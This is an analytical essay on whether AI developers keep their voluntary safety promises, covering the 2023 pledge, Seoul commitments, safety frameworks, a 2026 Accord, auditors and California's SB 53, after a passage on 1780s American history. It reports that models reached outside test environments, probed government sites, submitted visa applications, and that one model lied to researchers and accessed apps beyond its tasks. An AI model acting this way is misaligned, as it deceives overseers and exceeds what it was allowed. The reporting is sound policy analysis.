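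Congress also had real achievements without power to compel the states. Virginia gave up its claims north of the Ohio River in 1784, and by 1786 New York, Massachusetts and Connecticut had ceded most of theirs. Madison recalled in his *Preface to Notes of Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* that Maryland had started the process by delaying ratification of the Articles. A holdout could therefore sometimes improve an agreement. The states gave up much less by ceding land than by paying taxes, because their claims overlapped and were expensive to defend, every state would benefit from the land sales, and Connecticut kept a large tract along Lake Erie.

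On 13 July 1787, while the Convention was meeting, Congress passed the Northwest Ordinance to govern this territory. It provided for three to five new states on equal terms with the old ones, guaranteed jury trials and religious freedom, and banned slavery. Congress appointed the governor and judges, so it could govern settlers without going through a state legislature. But Madison wrote in Federalist No. 38 that Congress had acted in the West without any constitutional authority. A British garrison also still held Detroit, inside the territory.

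More recent historians have largely sided with the Constitution's supporters. Max Edling, in *A Revolution in Favor of Government* (2003), argues that those supporters wanted a government able to raise money and armies in a world of hostile empires. By that standard, Pennsylvania's payments to its own bondholders mattered little, because Congress could not borrow against Pennsylvania's taxes for the next war. George Van Cleve, in *We Have Not a Government* (2017), argues that disputes over debt, trade and the West had paralysed Congress, and that the Confederation was close to breaking up.

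Jensen and Ferguson are persuasive about the domestic economy and the domestic debt, which the states could handle themselves. Edling and Van Cleve are more convincing on France, the British forts and the defence of the frontier, which needed a national government that could act. The record of reform also supports Edling and Van Cleve, since the states ratified no amendment to the Articles in eight years. They came within one state of granting Congress an impost in 1782 and again in 1786.

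## What have AI developers promised, and what do the promises bind them to?

In the summer of 2023, no federal statute required companies to test AI models before releasing them. On 21 July, President Joe Biden announced that seven companies had promised to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to Longterm Wiki's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

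### The 2023 pledge and the Seoul commitments

The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm look for dangerous flaws in their models before release, a practice called red-teaming. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, to publish what their models could and could not do, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best available at the time. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

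Unlike a requisition, the 2023 pledge set no amounts or deadlines. A company that spent two days red-teaming a model and one that spent two months could both claim to have kept the pledge.

Biden made part of the pledge compulsory that October, when he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the government relying on voluntary commitments again.

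By then most of the same companies had made a stricter promise. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which a model's risks were intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia, so all six signatories of the 2026 Accord had already accepted the Seoul terms.

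The promise to stop was far more demanding than anything in the 2023 pledge, but each company chose its own thresholds. One developer might set its threshold at a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, and another at a model that could help an expert make a new one. Only one of them might then have to stop, even if both had built the same model.

### Safety frameworks and who may change them

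A typical safety framework covers a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and sets out extra safeguards for models whose abilities cross a threshold. Anthropic published the first prominent example in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI followed that December.

A company can rewrite its own framework. Under Anthropic's October 2024 version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Anthropic also promised to publish any change before it took effect. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and the company's leaders decide whether to adopt them. These procedures make a careless change less likely, but customers, rivals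 and governments that relied on the earlier version have no vote.

OpenAI's 2025 version also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and would announce the change publicly. Anthropic's framework had a similar provision at the time. These provisions made compliance conditional on what other developers did, so a company that lowered its safeguards on these terms would not be breaking its word. One careless developer could therefore release several others from part of what they had promised.

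### The executive order of June 2026

The federal government began asking for access to unreleased models again in 2026. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

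On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. It directed several departments to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could "provide the Federal Government with access to covered frontier models", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The access would begin up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The order rules out licensing, so a developer does not need the government's approval to release a model, regardless of test results.

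Developers had little reason to object. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", and OpenAI and Google also welcomed it.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer is cooperating. The order provides for classified benchmarks, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had no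 plans to publish it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test for hacking ability could help someone train a model to hide that ability. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish what a participating company has to do. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release the whole framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to new models.

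The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a new licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The think tank sees this as an implicit threat to every other developer.

The export controls show that the government can heavily penalize a developer without a new statute. But a penalty enforces a promise only if the company knows which conduct will trigger it. If officials can withdraw a model from the market for reasons they have not stated in advance, a developer has an incentive to stay on good terms with them, which may not require careful testing.

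### What the 2026 Accord asks for

The 2026 Accord is a page of text and a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI, because Musk has merged the two companies.

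Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal.
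- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Banks and other large firms have long managed risk in a similar way, with one group running the controls, another checking them and auditors reporting to the board. Suppose an engineer, to save time, switches off the software that flags any model trying to reach the internet during a test. The team that checks the controls should notice. If it does not, the auditor, who does not work for the engineer's manager, might notice and tell the directors.

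Most of the Accord concerns procedure of this kind. The main exception is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this provision to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments. Outsiders could also detect a violation of this provision more easily than of any other, because the owner of a hacked system may notice the intrusion, while nobody outside the company would notice a weak internal team.

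The verb "should" weakens all four layers, much as "recommend" weakened what the Treaty of Paris offered the Loyalists. But the signatories also agreed to carry out the measures without waiting for legislation, so the fairer reading is that they made a promise and did not define it precisely. Without that agreement, a company with no outside auditor could say that it had considered good advice and declined it. As the Accord stands, a company could probably satisfy the promise with a two-person team and a brief audit.

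The line about legislation is just as loose. According to Mascellino, the text allows that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into laws or regulations. It sets no date for that decision and names no event that would lead to it, so a signatory could agree to this line in good faith whether it wants legislation or hopes to avoid it. Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

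The Accord carries "no stated consequences" for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). It names no outside judge and does not require the companies to publish the auditor's findings. Its four layers also do not include a promise to hold back a dangerous model, although all six companies had accepted one under the Seoul commitments. The Accord does not cancel that earlier promise, so a developer that releases a model above its own threshold would still be breaking its Seoul commitment, which it made to a different audience.

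Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although both had joined the 2023 pledge and the Seoul commitments. They train their own large models and sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. In all, eleven of the sixteen companies in the 2023 pledge did not sign it, although several, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not frontier developers. No company's refusal could stop the Accord from taking effect, whereas Rhode Island alone could block the impost of 1781.

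### The Super Intelligence Force

The government's main body for following up on the Accord is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

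The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how its leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of hacks, security breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

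An effective reporting system would help with detection, the part of enforcement where voluntary commitments have been weakest, but it would still depend on the company at fault to report itself. A developer may keep quiet if it expects to be punished for what it reports, and has little reason to report promptly if it expects no consequences. Aviation regulators deal with this by giving some protection to pilots who promptly report their own mistakes and penalising those who hide them, but that approach requires the power to penalise, which those regulators already have.

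The leaders of the Force have so far only made threats. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, they warned all AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but did not specify what would follow. According to a White House account that Stan cites, participants in the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The Force may yet ask for some in February. For now, it can summon, question and embarrass the companies, and it resembles the committees that Congress formed in the 1780s to press the states for money.

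### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Of the four layers, the outside auditor matters most to anyone who does not already trust the company. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who may conduct the audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

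Desai describes a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then accepts a contract to judge them. Another auditor might agree to examine so little that its favourable report gives almost no information about the major risks, and customers could still mistake the report for a general endorsement. A developer that dislikes a finding could also press the auditor to soften it or narrow the audit's scope. She wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts, explain their methods and submit the auditors' work to independent review.

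Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that steered developers towards accredited firms, which is a good reason to be careful with her remedy. Some of the people best able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities work in small research groups, and strict accreditation could shut them out. Desai accepts that audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals.

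Her diagnosis doesn't depend on who sells audits. Congress made the law on financial auditing much stricter after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and the public learned that Enron's auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it. It barred auditors from designing the financial information systems of the public companies they audit, which is close to Desai's example, and created a board to inspect audit firms. The Accord has no similar ban or inspection board, and it lets each developer choose, pay and replace its own auditor.

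The companies could fix part of this themselves by adopting a shared definition, since they agreed in the Accord to meet regularly and set standards for AI safety. They would then be writing the rules for their own inspectors, but a shared definition would still be better than six private ones because outsiders could compare the results.

### The deadlines of 3 December 2026

The September text had no dates. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Force met the six companies on Thursday 3 December to set some. The White House published the result on social media that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

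By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The dates are an improvement. In November a company without an auditor could say it was still looking, but from 1 January it will have missed a deadline. The dates also help a company that will comply only if its rivals do, because it can find out within weeks whether they are keeping their promises, provided they disclose it.

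The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so an auditor that starts work in early January may have no agreed standard to measure the controls against. The standards are internal, so each company decides its own minimum. The companies accepted no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could hire an auditor on 30 December, receive the report in 2028 and still meet every deadline on the list.

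The companies have to announce only the roadmap, and a journalist can check on New Year's Day whether all six have done so. The public will learn whether a company has formed a team, hired an auditor or convened its directors only if the company or the government chooses to disclose it.

### How the promises score

The table scores each promise on the four parts of enforcement, counting only what the promise or order itself provides. A regulator or court might still act on a broken promise under another law.

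| Promise | Clear duty | Way to detect a breach | Body that judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge, July 2023 | Weak: no amounts or dates | Weak: companies report on themselves | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Mixed: a date for publishing a framework, but companies set their own thresholds | Mixed: anyone can see whether a framework exists, but not whether the company follows it | None | None |
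| Safety frameworks | Mixed: often specific, but the company can rewrite them | Weak: most tests happen inside the company | The company | None |
| Access under the June 2026 order | Unknown: the framework is secret | Good for the government, poor for everyone else | Unknown | None in the order |
| 2026 Accord, September | Weak: "should", with no minimum standard | Mixed: an outside auditor, but it reports to the board | The company's own directors | None |
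| Deadlines of December 2026 | Mixed: clear dates, loose content | Mixed: the roadmap is public, the rest need not be | None named | None |

Some of these scores are debatable. The Accord's board committee could deserve more credit as a judge, because directors have legal duties and can dismiss the chief executive. But they owe those duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. If a delay would protect the public but lose the company its lead over a rival, the directors would be judging a promise that shareholders might prefer the company to break.

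## Have AI developers kept their promises?

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept the pledge they made to it in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by using public documents to score all sixteen signatories.

The researchers divided the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, one commitment became four questions about whether the company empowered its trust and safety team, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came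 from the pledge's vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited the first group's business better. In that group, Inflection scored 37%, while the other six, all members of an industry safety association called the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%. The scores therefore cannot show whether signing early mattered or whether large AI developers publish more about safety anyway.

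Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. The average score is 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results section. The difference is whether Palantir gets full marks or none. At least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero either way.

### What a score of 53% can show

A company may score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, promised to tell the public anything. Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect model weights, which are very expensive to produce, and good reason not to describe how they do it. The low score on weight security is therefore better evidence that companies disclosed little than that they neglected security. Still, outsiders cannot check whether companies kept the promise, and Wang and colleagues point out that some companies did publish something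 about each of the three security measures they looked for.

A point can also overstate how well a company kept its promise. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no such models and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two organisations that fight child exploitation, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

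Every question also counts equally, so testing whether a model can help with biological weapons earns one point, the same as supporting courses for students and workers.

The companies' own accounts cannot replace this kind of scoring. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information because it had published material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

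The study also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, might have tested their models just as much without it. The 53% is best read as the share of promises for which companies published adequate evidence. It isn't comparable to the states' record on requisitions, which can be measured in dollars, because the promises differ in size.

### Missing and late documents

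The Seoul commitments of 2024 are simpler to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In its update for the Paris summit that month, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. Anthropic had published its framework even earlier. Both companies had therefore published frameworks before they made the promise, so keeping it required little of them.

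Others were slower. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. Two signatories, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu), still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, has a panel of seven experts grade the companies.

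| Developer | Among the original Seoul signatories | Has published a framework | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

All five developers with a framework had signed at Seoul. The promise may have led them to write one, but these five are also the large American companies, and the institute notes that they were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

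Reports on individual models have come late too. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety report on it some weeks later. Google had described the early version as experimental, but sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. A safety report published after a model's release can still help researchers, but nobody can use it to argue for delaying that release.

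### How good are the frameworks?

The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, with clear definitions and provision for outside review. They found few quantitative thresholds in any company's framework. If a company says it will act when a model gives "significant" help to someone making a weapon, outsiders can't tell which test result would count as significant.

The reviewers also asked who could stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. xAI named no decision-maker, which in their view made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

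These grades measure how well a company has written its rules. A developer could earn a B for an excellent framework and then ignore it, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. Five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire; for the first time, xAI did not. The overall grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+, are an even weaker measure of whether companies kept their promises, because they credit actions that no company had promised to take, such as endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses.

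### Promises that depend on rivals

Most of the early frameworks included a commitment to halt development. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists such commitments among the frameworks' shared features in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

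OpenAI's change was the April 2025 clause on rivals that release dangerous models without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a rival's model already gives anyone the recipe for a known pathogen, OpenAI adds little danger by answering the same question and loses customers by refusing.

The argument is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled model is dangerous whatever the first one does. And if OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a careless developer, another company with a similar clause can cite OpenAI as a more respectable precedent. The institute's reviewers feared this kind of race to the bottom. The condition for lowering safeguards may not be hard to meet, given what the reviewers thought of xAI's thresholds.

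Companies have attached similar conditions to their calls for restraint. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, every offer required several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. No offer specified what would trigger or end the pause, or who would judge. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

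A company that offers to stop if its rivals also stop does not have to change anything until they accept. A sincere offer is still useful, because the company has to tell its rivals on what terms it would stop, but a company that never intends to stop can make the same offer.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause was the best known. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

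On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version that dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports the reasons. One executive had told TIME it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred more flexible responses over a rule that tied the company "to the mast". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

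Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked and adding transparency and accountability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does add published risk reports, a roadmap for safety work and rules for choosing outside reviewers. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In effect, Anthropic promised more disclosure than before but weakened its commitment to stop.

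In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many close observers believed the company had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything, and many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because a promise to pause had become a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors.

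Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The policy had always allowed for amendment, and changing it before a pause was due is different from reaching the threshold and continuing. But the pledge was meant for a time when stopping would be expensive, and a company that can delete it before then has promised very little. Anthropic had also made the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. That promise makes no exception for what competitors do, and Anthropic cannot amend it alone. If its leaders continue past an intolerable risk because a rival is doing so, that will be a clearer breach.

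The reasoning about competitors deserves more sympathy than it got. A company that stops alone bears the whole loss, and its customers may move to a less careful developer. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the pledge in 2023, and much of the pledge's value came from the claim that the company would stop even if its competitors didn't.

Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy, effective on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. Including the version before these, four took effect in about three months, while the one before those four had lasted nine months. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show outsiders the recent changes.

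### OpenAI pauses twice

Several developers, including OpenAI, disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached outside systems in ways nobody intended. OpenAI then stopped some of its work, though no law required it to.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Separately, it had determined on 7 August that its upcoming Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest category in its framework.

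OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI was partly keeping a promise when it paused. Its framework required adequate safeguards during development for any model that reached the critical category, even if the company never released it. It also acted without waiting for its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not follow because it believed its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause.

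The pause was only partial. Smaller-scale training continued, and Axios observed that neither company was stopping. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that outsiders would have used to judge it. GPT-6 Astra reached the public by 11 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. Computing power was so scarce that OpenAI had frozen new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reports. Delaying a training run may cost less when paying customers can use the chips, although there is no evidence that this was the motive.

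The second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models, said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The government was not asking for a pause. Trump told reporters that same week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

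### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, days after the second pause began, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during tests. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, an ability customers pay for.

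This is the best evidence in favour of voluntary restraint, because the company had a finished product, a launch date and no regulator to stop it. But customers do not want an agent that lies to them or opens applications without permission, so a careful manufacturer might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It seems to have lost weeks of sales and a good deal of work through its restraint, but not its place among the leading developers.

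### Warnings that executives set aside

A New York Times report published the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation makes the pauses look less impressive. According to Business Standard's version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had written to top executives months before the incidents, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

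Outside researchers told the newspaper that they had found some flaws that exposed staff messages and others that could have exposed users' chats, and that OpenAI at first ignored their reports. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

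OpenAI's own August statement lends the employees some support. The company acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had focused on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and use of models with tools. It had put its schedule first when the danger was still hypothetical, then accepted a much longer delay after the danger had become public.

In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed safety staff involved in investigating one of the incidents. Three former employees published a letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The dismissals do not by themselves prove retaliation, but they may discourage other employees from writing to an executive, and employees are often the only people who can notice a broken promise early.

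OpenAI has since started a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes the pilot's arrangements for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors could eventually find out what a company does when it publishes nothing, which Wang and colleagues could not. But OpenAI chose the assessors and is free to end the pilot.

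### Which promises do companies keep?

The 2025 study is the best source because it covers small promises as well as famous ones. The table shows how many of the sixteen companies earned the point for each of a selection of these promises. The last column is a judgement about incentives, although Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the first result to market forces.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | Commercial benefit to the company |
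|---|---:|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 | High, since it advertises the product |
| Join a forum on AI safety | 16 | Some, at little cost |
| State what the model should not be used for | 15 | Some protection if a customer misuses it |
| Have outsiders look for dangerous flaws | 8 | Mixed: finds faults early but can delay a launch |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 | Mixed: reassures some buyers but exposes weaknesses |
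| Look for flaws across all the listed risks | 2 | Low for risks that customers never see |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | Low, apart from goodwill |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 | Low |

Companies most often kept the promises that were easy to keep or helped to sell the product. One exception is teaching the public about AI, which could win customers. No company earned that point, perhaps because the researchers found the wording of the promise so vague. Anthropic and OpenAI earned the points for testing all the listed risks and for giving the government access to their models, which shows that some developers do more than the market demands. Both companies also market themselves as careful, though, so these steps may help sales too.

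Promises to pause are among the most expensive to keep, and four leading developers had weakened theirs by the summer of 2026. Within months, OpenAI, one of the four, had paused twice and cancelled a model, so its written promise was a poor guide to what it would do. Public alarm over the incidents and the prospect of lawsuits probably influenced the timing of these decisions more than anything in its framework.

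## Who can penalise an AI developer that breaks its word?

No federal agency has the job of punishing an AI developer for breaking a safety promise. But California can fine a developer that departs from its own published framework, the European Commission can fine one that breaches the EU's AI Act, and customers, investors and victims can sue under much older laws.

| Who can act | Trigger | Largest penalty | Use by December 2026 |
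|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Breaking its own framework, misleading the public, missing a report | $1 million per violation | A watchdog accused OpenAI of a breach in February |
| New York State, under the RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| European Commission | Breaching the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |
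| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceiving consumers | Usually an order first, then about $53,000 for each breach of it | Used against broken privacy promises |
| Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Misleading people who buy shares | Investors' losses, plus fines | Small SEC cases over false AI claims in 2024 |
| People harmed by a model | Hacking, injury, unfair business practices | Damages or a court order | Suits against OpenAI and others |

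### How SB 53 turns a framework into a legal duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

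The penalty clause in California's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), covers a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a developer's framework says that outside biologists will test each new model before release. Skipping the test in 2025 would have broken a promise, but skipping it now would also break California law, and the state would not have to show that the model hurt anyone.

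The company still writes the framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects it must address, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and the use of outside assessors, but lets the company set the thresholds. The company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause without breaking this part of the law, but it could not lawfully have kept the pledge on its website and ignored it.

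SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For the smallest company that the framework rules cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a developer would gain $20 million by releasing a model a month early, a single fine would not deter it even if it was certain to be caught. How strongly the fines deter developers will depend largely on whether courts count each skipped test as a separate violation. Customers and rivals cannot sue under the Act if the attorney general does nothing, as the National Law Review points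 out.

### The first tests of SB 53

The first public accusation under California's new AI safety law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for hacking but left out safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The dispute is about what OpenAI's own framework means, and a company that drafts its framework loosely can usually defend itself this way.

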